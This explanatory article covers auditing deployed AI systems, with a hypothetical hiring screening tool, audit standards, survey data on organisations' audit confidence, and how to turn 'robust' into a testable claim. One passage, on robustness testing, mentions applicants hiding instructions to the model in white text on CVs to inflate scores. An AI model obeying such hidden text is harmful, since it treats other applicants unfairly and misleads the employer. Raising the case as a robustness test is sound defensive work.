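# Why AI systems in use are hard to audit: organisations' confidence, evidence of compliance and what auditors can check

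## What is an audit of an AI system, and what is there to check?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent examination of the system, or of an organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The name and much of the method come from financial accounting, where outside accountants check whether a company's accounts follow the rules. AI auditing is newer. *Auditing large language models* (2023), which proposes a scheme for examining AI that generates text, traces the field to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues.

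Lawmakers and companies now both seek audits of AI systems. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some software that employers use in hiring. The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and therefore requires documentation, logging and risk management, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson describe in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Technology companies also pay firms such as Deloitte and KPMG to examine their AI. Most organisations that use AI did not build it, which complicates the auditor's work.

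### An employer and its screening tool

An imaginary employer receives 20,000 job applications a year and screens them with a vendor's language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to written instructions. This one runs on the vendor's computers. For each applicant, the employer's software sends the vendor a CV, a job description and a page of scoring instructions. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short summary. Applicants who score 70 or more go to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. The employer's software emails everyone else a rejection.

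The vendor is the provider because it develops the AI or puts it on the market, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the AI in its own work. In practice, many vendors rent their model from a larger developer, which adds a third company to the chain. The employer wants to show a regulator, a works council or a rejected applicant that the tool treats men and women alike and that recruiters actually review its output.

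### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a subject, which here could be the screening tool, the department that runs it or the vendor's model. It also needs criteria, the requirements against which the auditor judges the subject, such as an article of a law, a clause of a standard or a number. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard that accountants follow when they examine something other than historical accounts, uses customer satisfaction to show why criteria matter. One evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they could reach different conclusions about the same shop.

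A well-known example in AI is COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives, meaning people it rated as likely to reoffend who did not. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion. An auditor therefore cannot examine whether the screening tool is fair until someone sets a specific test, such as whether women pass the threshold at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men.

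Audit evidence is the information auditors use to reach a conclusion, including documents, logs, interviews and test results. Auditors ask whether they have enough of it and whether it is relevant and reliable. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), states that collecting more of the same evidence does not make up for its poor quality. Auditors of AI systems have no settled rule for how much evidence is enough.

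The auditor must be independent. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) count auditors as independent if they have no contract with the organisation under audit, or if the organisation pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as it does with financial auditors.

The last part of an audit is the conclusion, which distinguishes an audit from a test. A test produces observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions. For example, the employer does a test if it runs 500 old CVs through its tool and tabulates the scores. An auditor has to judge whether those observations, together with everything else in the file, adequately support a claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*.

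Not everyone uses the words this way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technical examinations and prefers "assurance" for the combination of technical and process checks, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Lam and colleagues do not count investigations by outsiders without adequate access, such as ProPublica's, as audits in the conventional sense. A claim that somebody "audited" a system therefore deserves little weight until the reader knows the criteria and the conclusion.

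### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people outside the audited organisation. Auditors offer two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the employer's report on its screening tool is correct in all material respects". Limited assurance is lower and rests on less work, and the auditor says only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the report is materially wrong".

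Limited assurance can involve much less work than reasonable assurance. An auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff and comparisons of aggregate figures, and do little or no testing of controls. (A control is any routine that prevents or catches errors, such as a second recruiter's check on rejections.) Under the IAASB standard, limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above a level that would "clearly" matter to the reader to just below reasonable assurance, and auditors do not ordinarily express the level as a number. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the standard requires auditors to summarise what they did.

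An audit's level of assurance is separate from its verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a scale of assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies, notes that an auditor can conclude with high assurance that an organisation's safeguards are very poor.

The verdict itself, the auditor's opinion, takes one of four forms:

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | In the employer's case |
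|---|---|---|
| Positive (unmodified) | The evidence supports the claim in all material respects | The published pass rates match the records |
| Qualified | The claim holds "except for" a confined problem | The rates match, except for March, when the logs are missing |
| Adverse | The claim is materially wrong, and the error pervades it | The employer counted only applicants whom recruiters had already seen |
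| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence for any conclusion | The employer kept no scores |

A disclaimer means that the auditor does not know, though it is easily mistaken for a mild form of failure. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the procedures they performed, because a list might overshadow the disclaimer. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a long account of interviews and policy documents could reassure readers about a tool whose behaviour nobody was able to check.

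### Who does the examining

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits and usually report to the board. In a customer audit, a buyer uses whatever rights its contract gives it to examine a supplier, as when the employer sends a team to review the vendor. In a third-party audit, someone independent of both the buyer and the supplier carries out the examination.

Internal auditors can see almost everything, but outsiders tend not to believe them. Verma and colleagues say this is partly because organisations run internal audits in many different ways, and partly because they rarely share the results externally. Managers may also ignore findings that threaten the business. Third-party auditors are more credible than internal ones, but they have less access.

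Third-party auditors can work in two ways, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment and indirect verification. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In an indirect verification, the employer runs them and submits documents, and the auditor then interviews staff and checks whether the documents are true, perhaps by watching someone repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification because it scales better and because, in their view, an auditor who ran the tests may lack the distance to judge them. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. All of them list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that has performed such audits, which is a reason for some caution about their preference for the more efficient method.

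### Three things called an "AI audit"

Confusion about AI audits often arises because it is unclear what is being audited. *Auditing large language models* distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. A model audit examines the capabilities and limitations of a trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines the intended function of one product built on the model and that product's effects over time.

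That scheme applies governance audits to the companies that develop models. It leaves out the many firms that build on those models, because auditing so many scattered firms would be hard. Lam and colleagues nonetheless wrote short governance criteria for audits of hiring tools. A party must be accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes, its duties must be clear, and there must be evidence that it carried them out.

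The employer could satisfy all three. Suppose its head of recruitment is in charge of the tool, with written duties and the power to block changes, and the employer has minutes of quarterly reviews. It passes a governance audit. An application auditor then counts six months of outcomes. Of 5,000 men who applied, 2,000 scored 70 or more, a selection rate of 40%. Of 5,000 women, 1,400 did, a rate of 28%. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The tool fails if the criterion is the four-fifths rule, a US yardstick with a threshold of 0.80.

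The vendor's model might have passed a model audit in which it gave equal scores to CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex. That result is consistent with the 0.70, because the employer could have instructed the model to mark down career breaks, and a larger share of the women who applied than of the men could have taken one.

Conversely, a small firm may have a tool with an impact ratio of 0.97 but nobody responsible for it. The firm would pass the application audit and fail the governance audit, and if the ratio fell the next year, nobody would be monitoring it. A management-system certificate attests that an organisation has the required processes for managing AI, so it belongs with governance audits and contains no finding about how any one system behaves.

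*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes another kind of audit, for companies that develop the most capable models. A system-level audit tests controls in live operation, checking whether logs capture the relevant interactions and whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on. The employer's auditor can run similar tests, such as checking whether the system records a recruiter's decision to override a score.

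### What a system in use consists of

The career-break example shows why "the AI" is too broad a subject for an audit. The employer's system has at least six parts, with different owners.

| Part | In the employer's system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that returns the score and summary | Vendor |
| Instructions | The page of scoring guidance, plus any standing instructions the vendor adds | Employer for its own page; vendor for its additions, which the employer may never see |
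| Connected data | CVs, job descriptions, applicant records | Employer, though applicants write the CVs |
| Tools | Functions that look up records and send rejection emails | Employer, often with software from other suppliers |
| Threshold | The cut-off of 70 | Employer |
| People | Recruiters who read the scores and act on them | Employer |

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, arrived at a similar division after screening 4,259 documents and analysing the 58 that dealt with audits of how AI systems fit together. Their six elements are data, model, output, user interaction, deployment and the surrounding ecosystem. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who counted the measures that researchers have proposed for responsible AI and found that about 57% target the model and 3% the full system. This distribution is awkward for deployers because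 the model is the part they control least.

Failures can arise entirely outside the model. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that splits its list of candidates into pages, so that people on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. Two applicants with almost the same score can have very different prospects. An auditor would miss this by examining only the scores, or by calculating impact ratios from the threshold rather than from actual invitations to interview.

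According to Davis and colleagues, firms that build a model into their own systems may also have to answer for failures even though they have little control over the model, and the AI Act does not make clear how much a firm can modify a system before taking on further legal obligations. Firms can lose access to a model without warning, as Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, did with Anthropic's Claude models. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

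### What the auditor can see, and how evidence is gathered

Owotogbe and colleagues define three terms that AI auditors use to describe their access to a system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and its internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the system and run it, such as code, documentation, data, internal test results and logs.

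According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, outside researchers and users have black-box access, and trusted third parties have something in between. This division fits a company that audits its own model, but the employer has only black-box access to the vendor's model. The employer can give an auditor its instructions, logs and recruitment records, but only the vendor can provide further access to the model. Researchers have begun to measure how much each kind of access adds to an auditor's findings.

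Whatever access they are given, auditors have a traditional set of techniques for gathering evidence. The PCAOB lists seven, five of which are the most relevant to auditing AI systems.

Inspection means examining records or objects. The auditor might read the employer's change log to see who approved the cut-off of 70. Observation means watching people do their work, such as a recruiter going through the day's summaries. It covers only what happens while the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched. A recruiter who normally accepts every score may read more carefully with an auditor in the room. Inquiry means asking people who know. Inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works, so an auditor who hears that "a human reviews every decision" still needs to find evidence that the reviews happened.

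Confirmation is a written answer that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. The vendor, for example, could confirm which version of the model handled the employer's requests between January and June. An answer from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than the company's own files, although a vendor answering questions about its own product has interests too. In re-performance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff performed, such as applying the employer's review rules to a batch of past applications. The remaining two techniques are recalculation, such as checking the arithmetic behind the 0.70, and analytical procedures, such as comparing pass rates from month to month and investigating a jump.

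Re-performance is harder to interpret when the model is part of the procedure. An auditor might send the vendor a CV that scored 71 in February and get back a score of 68. The difference may be due to tampering, a new model version or ordinary variation.

### The assumption of consistency

Financial auditors treat software as dependable while it is unchanged. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* lets auditors expect an automated control to work consistently unless somebody changes the program or the permanent data it uses. Once auditors have established that the control works, they can check that nobody has changed it. PCAOB rules let US auditors go further, with a method called benchmarking. They test an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years they may rely on that result without repeating the test, provided that the company's general controls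 over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective and the control itself is unchanged. Benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software whose code customers cannot modify.

The employer's tool is purchased software that the employer cannot alter. That would reassure a financial auditor, but here it is a reason for doubt, because the vendor can alter the tool on its own computers and the employer's change log will still show no changes.

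Even if the system doesn't change, its outputs may vary. *AI Assurance* (2026), which sets out a testing strategy for companies' AI systems, argues that conventional software testing depends on the same input producing the same output, whereas an AI system can respond differently to the same prompt. It concludes that every principle of conventional testing therefore fails, which is too strong. People operate many of the controls that auditors check, so auditors have long dealt with controls that work only most of the time. They draw samples and estimate an error rate. In the same way, the employer's auditor could send 200 CVs through the tool five times each and count how many receive scores on both sides of 70. This takes more work than testing once, but it is feasible.

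The tool's inputs change too. Applicants may learn which phrases score well and rewrite their CVs, so a threshold that worked one year selects different people the next. The PCAOB standard describes a simple version of this problem in financial auditing, where a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops being effective when negative amounts begin to appear, even though nobody has changed the program. This is one of several reasons financial auditors renew a baseline from time to time. A screening tool takes in free text from thousands of applicants, and that text changes constantly.

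An auditor can use sampling to measure an unreliable system as long as they know which system the sample came from. If the vendor replaces the model in June without notice, samples taken in March and September come from different tools.

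## How confident are organisations that they would pass an audit?

Between February and May 2026, two firms asked people at US companies whether their organisations would pass an AI audit, and the answers look contradictory. The *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) by Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory group, found that 78% of 950 senior business leaders did not feel strongly confident that their organisation would pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Schellman (2026), a firm that audits and certifies companies, reported that 74% of 525 professionals believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27% called their governance programmes fully mature.

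Both firms' figures can be true. The two surveys have little in common beyond the country and the year.

| | Grant Thornton | Schellman |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 23 February to 18 March | 13 April to 11 May |
| Respondents | 950 senior leaders, about three-quarters of them in operations or finance | 525 people who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI |
| Kind of audit | Independent AI governance audit | AI compliance audit |
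| Deadline | Within 90 days | Today |
| Answer counted as confident | "Very confident" | Believes it could pass |
| Share confident | 22% | 74% |

### Which answers count as confident

The surveys probably differ most in which answers they counted. Grant Thornton's 78% includes everyone who did not choose "very confident". Suppose the head of recruitment at the imaginary employer thinks the screening tool would probably pass, but knows that the March logs are missing and the other records are spread across three departments. She would not say she was very confident, so Grant Thornton would count her in the 78%. If Schellman asked whether her company could pass, she might well say yes and be counted in the 74%.

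Grant Thornton has published part of the distribution of answers for three industries. In *Insurance insights* (2026), 24% of 100 insurance executives were very confident, and 68% said that controls existed but the evidence was fragmented across teams and tools. *Asset management insights* (2026) gives 22% and 72% for another 100 respondents. The second figure in each pair is probably the middle answer to the same question, because the very confident insurers also mentioned evidence, saying they could pass "with centralized evidence". If so, the remaining 8% of insurance executives and 6% of asset management respondents were not confident. *Banking insights* (2026) gives only the top and bottom answers for 50 bankers, with 18% fully confident and 20% not confident, which leaves 62% for the middle answer.

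| Industry | Very or fully confident | In between | Not confident, or another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 24% | 68% | 8% (by subtraction) |
| Asset management | 22% | 72% | 6% (by subtraction) |
| Banking | 18% | 62% (by subtraction) | 20% |

Of these 250 people, 22% gave the top answer, the same share as in the whole sample. About 68% gave the middle one and 10% the bottom one. If Grant Thornton had counted the top two answers as confident, the figure for these industries would have been about 90% instead of 22%. Schellman's 74% lies between the two. These three financial industries may not represent the other seven, but in them, most of the people whom Grant Thornton describes as lacking strong confidence seem to think they have controls but would struggle to assemble the proof, and do not seem to expect to fail.

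That distinction becomes less clear as the result is repeated. Grant Thornton's report describes leaders as lacking "strong confidence". The press release, Grant Thornton (2026), describes them as lacking "full confidence", which is a weaker finding because someone can be strongly confident without being fully confident. A headline in the legal press, Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*, omits the qualifier.

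### Who answered, and about which audit

The choice of respondents also helps to explain the gap. Schellman recruited people who work on AI governance, so many of them were assessing their own work. Grant Thornton surveyed 390 people from operations, 313 from finance, 234 from IT and 13 chief executives or managing partners. In its report, *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters*, 47% of chief information and technology officers were very confident of passing, against 30% of chief financial officers and a lower share of chief operating officers. Schellman's respondents probably resemble the technology officers more than the finance or operations officers.

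Schellman asked about an audit today and got a higher figure than the survey that gave organisations 90 days, even though time to prepare should make an audit easier.

Neither firm said what the audit would consist of, so each respondent had to imagine the criteria. Grant Thornton's press release explains that references to an audit are "in a conceptual sense only". The firm's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* concedes that no widely accepted standard yet exists for an independent audit of AI governance and controls. Johnny Lee, a partner there, nonetheless advises boards to ask managers whether they could pass one, "even if there's no such audit today". Schellman's phrase "AI compliance audit" doesn't specify which rules the organisation would have to comply with. Of its respondents, 89% had taken some action to prepare for US regulations and 29% for the EU's AI Act, so many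 could reasonably have expected to pass an audit against US regulations and fail one against the AI Act. Schellman's public summaries also omit the exact question and the answer options, so readers can't tell how sure a respondent had to be to count among the 74%.

Schellman announced its results under the headline "74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI, Only 27% Actually Are". The second half is wrong, because nobody audited these companies and the 27% is a self-assessment, like the 74%. The 27% also measures something other than audit-readiness, since a company can pass an audit with a programme that its own staff regard as unfinished. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) describes the gap more carefully, as the difference between having governance activities and being able to prove that they will hold up.

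Schellman's questions about particular documents give better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents reported having a formal AI governance policy, which leaves 43% without one. Even if the 26% who did not say they could pass an audit all lacked a policy, at least 17% of respondents expected to pass without one. Only 44% had AI-specific procedures for handling incidents, so by the same arithmetic at least 30% expected to pass without them. A governance auditor would probably ask for the policy early on, though some audit criteria might not require either document.

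### Experience with AI, and "more likely to pass"

Organisations that say they are further along in adopting AI are much more confident that they would pass an audit. In Grant Thornton's survey, 7% of respondents at organisations still piloting AI were very confident of passing, compared with 74% at those that had fully integrated it. None of the 28 respondents at organisations still exploring AI, the earliest stage, were very confident. Respondents at fully integrated organisations made up only 14% of the sample, or about 133 people, but gave nearly half of all the "very confident" answers.

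Grant Thornton then claims on the same page that the fully integrated group is "10 times more likely to pass" such an audit. The figure is evidently 74 divided by 7, a ratio of confidence. It doesn't measure the likelihood of passing, because the survey did not include any audits. In its press release, the firm warns that the answers reflect perceptions and that the correlations are not evidence of causation, but it ignores both warnings in the report.

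The survey took place once, so the organisations piloting AI and those that have fully integrated it are different, although Grant Thornton calls them "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". Governance might well improve as a company gains experience. But companies with good controls might also integrate AI sooner, or optimistic managers might rate both integration and audit readiness highly. The last possibility deserves some weight because respondents rated their own integration. Grant Thornton itself, in *Technology industry* (2026), tells executives to demand proof, such as changed workflows and measured results, when their teams describe AI as fully integrated.

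The figures on boards should be read with similar caution. Among organisations whose boards had been briefed on AI, set expectations for its governance and built it into regular oversight, 37% of respondents were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 22% overall. Only 11% of the sample had boards that had done all three.

Executives disagree most about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as looking up an applicant's record and sending the rejection. Grant Thornton found that 54% of chief operating officers named regulatory and compliance uncertainty as a top concern about agents, against 42% of chief financial officers and 20% of technology chiefs. Another 23% of technology chiefs had no concerns about introducing agents. They may understand the systems better than their colleagues do, or they may regard compliance as someone else's responsibility.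 Technology staff were less confident about AI generally than their chiefs. Only 36% were very confident in their ability to introduce it across the enterprise, compared with 75% of chief information officers. An auditor who relied on interviews could therefore form quite different views of a company depending on whom they interviewed.

### What organisations know about their own systems

In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% agreed that their AI controls need to work better (Pogorelec, 2026), but someone could agree with that and still expect to pass an audit comfortably. Questions about particular abilities are more useful than broad questions about confidence because they leave respondents less room for interpretation.

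ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 3,400 professionals. ISACA (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour or less and 7% thought it would take longer. A fifth did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation. These figures measure what individuals know, and a privacy specialist may not know how to shut down a system that a colleague could stop in minutes. Even so, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, more than the 39% who could estimate how long a shutdown would take.

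In 2025 EY, one of the largest accounting firms, tested what executives knew. It surveyed 975 executives who oversaw AI at companies with annual sales above $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025), and asked them to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks. On average 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11% (EY, 2025). Specialists could dispute some of the answers EY counted as correct, but this is one of the few results in this literature that does not depend on respondents' opinion of themselves, and the 12% is much lower than the confidence figures.

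EY (2026) returned to the subject in a September 2026 announcement, which concluded that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their deployment of AI and autonomous systems. The detailed figures come from a second-hand summary by an AI governance adviser, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026). The survey covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these, 98% reported having a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 47% said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Having a policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone follows it. Even if the sample were random, the 26% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, because there were only 202 respondents.

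The result for agents depends heavily on the question, as it did for audits. Dataconomy reports that 95% of 235 security leaders at large enterprises doubted their ability to detect or contain misuse of AI agents, in a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and the software company Saviynt. That is far above EY's 26%, but it takes much less to doubt an ability than to concede that one lacks it, and containing misuse is harder than noticing that an agent exists. Security leaders may also know more about the weaknesses than other executives do.

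Few organisations report complete oversight of AI agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% had a mature governance model for agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that only 6% of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed by EY and Oxford Economics could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, although 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

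More organisations are confident about their suppliers' AI than formally assess its risks. Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition* reports findings from AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk management software. AuditBoard found that 92% of respondents were confident that they could see how third parties used AI, but only 67% reported formal, AI-specific risk assessments of those third parties. In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance*, 69% were confident that they could govern AI embedded in third-party tools. The imaginary employer would struggle to justify that confidence because it cannot see when its vendor changes the model.

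### Auditors' confidence in themselves

Internal auditors are less confident that they could audit AI than Schellman's respondents are that they could pass an audit. Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026) reports that 83% of audit leaders considered AI governance a priority for the year, but only 34% felt confident in their ability to address it. AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025) reports that 28% of 213 internal audit leaders surveyed worldwide were confident in their teams' ability to audit AI risks effectively.

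The 28% and 34% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show progress. Gartner, a research and advisory company, described confidence in addressing AI governance, which could include advising managers on a policy. AuditBoard asked about auditing, which is narrower and probably harder. It also found that 63% of organisations had no formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI, so their auditors had few internal rules to audit against. This is hard to reconcile with EY's finding that 98% of companies had a policy, though EY surveyed only large US public companies, ten months later.

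A lack of resources may be part of the problem. In AuditBoard's survey, 61% of audit leaders had flat or reduced budgets in 2025, and 57% had the same number of full-time staff despite wider duties. Gartner puts more emphasis on visibility, because auditors often lack a reliable list of the AI in use and can see little of vendors' models.

If most internal audit teams doubt that they can examine AI, few companies can be basing their expectation of passing on a thorough internal audit. A high pass rate would also be hard to interpret, because it could result from good systems or from auditors who lack the skill to find faults.

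### The sponsors' interest, and what formal reviews find

The firms behind these surveys sell help with the problem they measure. Grant Thornton says on its asset management page that it works with clients to close the gap it identified. Schellman certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISACA offers credentials in AI audit, AuditBoard sells software to auditors, and EY sells both assurance and advice. These commercial interests seem to have influenced the headlines, though they do not make the numbers false. Grant Thornton found that few leaders were very confident and Schellman found that most respondents were confident, yet both firms told companies that they were not ready.

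The surveys are reasonable evidence of how managers and auditors rate themselves and where they have doubts, but they do not show how many organisations would pass an audit. To measure that, competent auditors would have to examine a sample of organisations against the same criteria and publish their opinions, and there are no agreed criteria. Researchers could then also compare each organisation's forecast with its result to see whether its confidence was justified.

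EY's September survey comes closest to evidence of how audits turn out. According to Neely, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. This doesn't mean that 92% failed, because an auditor can find problems and still give a positive or qualified opinion. Companies may also choose their riskiest deployments for review, which would raise the figure. Still, a manager who expects a review to find no problems is probably wrong.

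Grant Thornton describes one such examination in its client success stories, which are advertisements and unlikely to be typical. A mutual insurer was using generative AI to summarise customer service calls, and had not checked whether the summaries were accurate or exposed personal information before other processes relied on them. The auditors compared the summaries with the recordings, tested for bias and examined the human review that was supposed to catch errors. They found inconsistent summaries, undocumented data-handling steps and weaknesses in the review.

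## What counts as evidence that an AI system complies?

The insurer's auditors could compare each summary with a recording of the call, but for many requirements for AI systems, auditors have no such record to compare against. A law or company policy may require a system to be fair, robust or transparent, and the auditor then has to work out what evidence would show that it is.

*ISA 500*, the IAASB's standard on evidence in financial audits, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). ISAE 3000 applies the same rule to other subjects, which would include an employer's claims about its screening tool. Suppose the employer claims that recruiters read each summary before deciding whom to interview. A thousand pages of training material would not be appropriate evidence, because they show only what the employer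 told recruiters to do. Records of three decisions would be appropriate, but there would be too few of them to support the claim.

The rule works well in financial auditing because accounting rules define what a correct figure is. Auditors have no such definition of "robust". ISAE 3000 therefore also requires suitable criteria, and Lam and colleagues note that these must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.

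The dispute over COMPAS showed that "fair" fails that requirement on its own, and "transparent" does too. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and decisions, and explainability as making its workings understandable to people. One auditor might pass the screening tool because the vendor publishes forty pages of documentation, while another might fail it because a rejected applicant cannot find out why she scored 62. The AI Act won't settle the disagreement, since it treats explainability as important but doesn't specify techniques for achieving it.

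### Turning "robust" into a claim that an auditor can check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers that fail to ensure this can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Owotogbe and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. To audit robustness, someone has to settle the claim, scope, metric, threshold, test and evidence, and two competent auditors could choose differently on each.

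The claim specifies which behaviour should stay the same, and under what change. One auditor might choose the claim that a CV's layout does not affect whether the applicant passes. Another, worried about applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, might choose the claim that such text cannot raise a score. Evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, since the tool could treat all layouts alike and still give a score of 95 to anyone who hides the right sentence.

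The scope determines which parts of the system the claim covers. Suppose both auditors choose to test CV layout. The first sends plain text directly to the vendor's model. The second uploads PDF files through the employer's application portal, where conversion software scrambles two-column CVs before they reach the model. Only the second auditor would find the problem. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and to explain how any lack of access limits the conclusion. They added this requirement late, after two practitioners pointed out that it was missing from their list.

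The metric is the quantity that the auditor reports. For example, changing the layout might move scores by only one point on average, but if many scores are near the cut-off of 70, 3% of applicants might switch between pass and fail. An auditor who reported the average change would call the tool steady. An auditor who reported the overall pass rate would find no effect if as many applicants switched to a pass as to a fail. The share of applicants whose outcome changes seems the best metric here because the outcome is what matters to applicants.

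The threshold separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. With 20,000 applicants a year, a 5% limit would allow up to 1,000 changed outcomes, and a 1% limit up to 200. At 3%, the tool meets the first limit but not the second, and the word "appropriate" does not specify which limit the auditor should use. Any exact threshold will separate some cases that are nearly alike. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 128 practitioners about requirements the researchers had proposed, and labelled a requirement "strongly supported" if at least 75% agreed with it. One requirement received the label because 97 people agreed with it, while another missed it with 94.

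An audit's numerical result comes from a test whose design depends partly on what the auditor presumes. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, the null hypothesis, and asks whether the data are surprising enough to overturn it. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

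Suppose the limit is 5% and the auditor tests 100 CVs, of which three change outcome. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies would pass it, because this result gives no reason to reject that presumption. An auditor who presumes that it does not comply needs evidence that the true rate is below 5%, and would not pass the tool on the same result. If the true rate were exactly 5%, three or fewer outcomes would still change in about 26% of such samples. Finding 30 changed outcomes in 1,000 CVs would satisfy both auditors, because a tool with a true rate of 5% would produce 30 or fewer in under 1% of samples that size.

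"Sufficient" has a fairly exact meaning here, because the auditor chooses what risk of passing a bad tool or failing a good one to accept, and that determines the sample size. But a larger sample would not help if all 1,000 CVs came from accountants and the employer mostly hires nurses. The auditors could also disagree about how to treat the ordinary variation in a model's scores. One might subtract it to isolate the effect of layout, while the other might count every changed outcome because the applicant is harmed whatever the cause.

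Finally, the auditor needs evidence that connects the test to the system in use: the model version, the settings, the origin of the CVs and the logs for the period. One auditor may accept the vendor's own test report with these details, and another may insist on repeating the test. They may also disagree about how long the result remains valid. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, but one practitioner in their survey warned against repeating it after every minor change, so someone has to decide whether a new model version counts as minor.

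Once these choices are made, "the tool is robust" might become a more specific claim: for CVs submitted through the employer's portal between January and June, switching among four common layouts would change the outcome for no more than 5% of applicants, according to a test of 1,000 CVs on the model version recorded in the logs. An auditor can check this claim, though lawmakers or courts may still decide that 5% is too high or that layout was the wrong thing to test.

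Owotogbe and colleagues drew up their requirements from 74 earlier studies, and 81% of the practitioners' ratings agreed with them. This agreement is weak evidence that the requirements would work, because about four-fifths of the respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and it is easy to agree with statements about what an audit "should" do. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. For now, they are mainly useful as a checklist of choices that an audit report should disclose.

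### What each kind of evidence can support

For other requirements too, an auditor has to match each piece of evidence to a claim it can support. Most of the evidence in an employer's file supports a narrower claim than the employer would like.

| Evidence | Example | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that recruiters must read each summary | The employer set a rule and made someone responsible for it | Recruiters follow the rule |
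| Log | Scores and recruiters' decisions, with times | The system recorded these events for these applicants | The scores were right, or nothing happened outside the log |
| Interview | A recruiter's account of how she uses the scores | Staff understand the procedure in this way | The procedure works |
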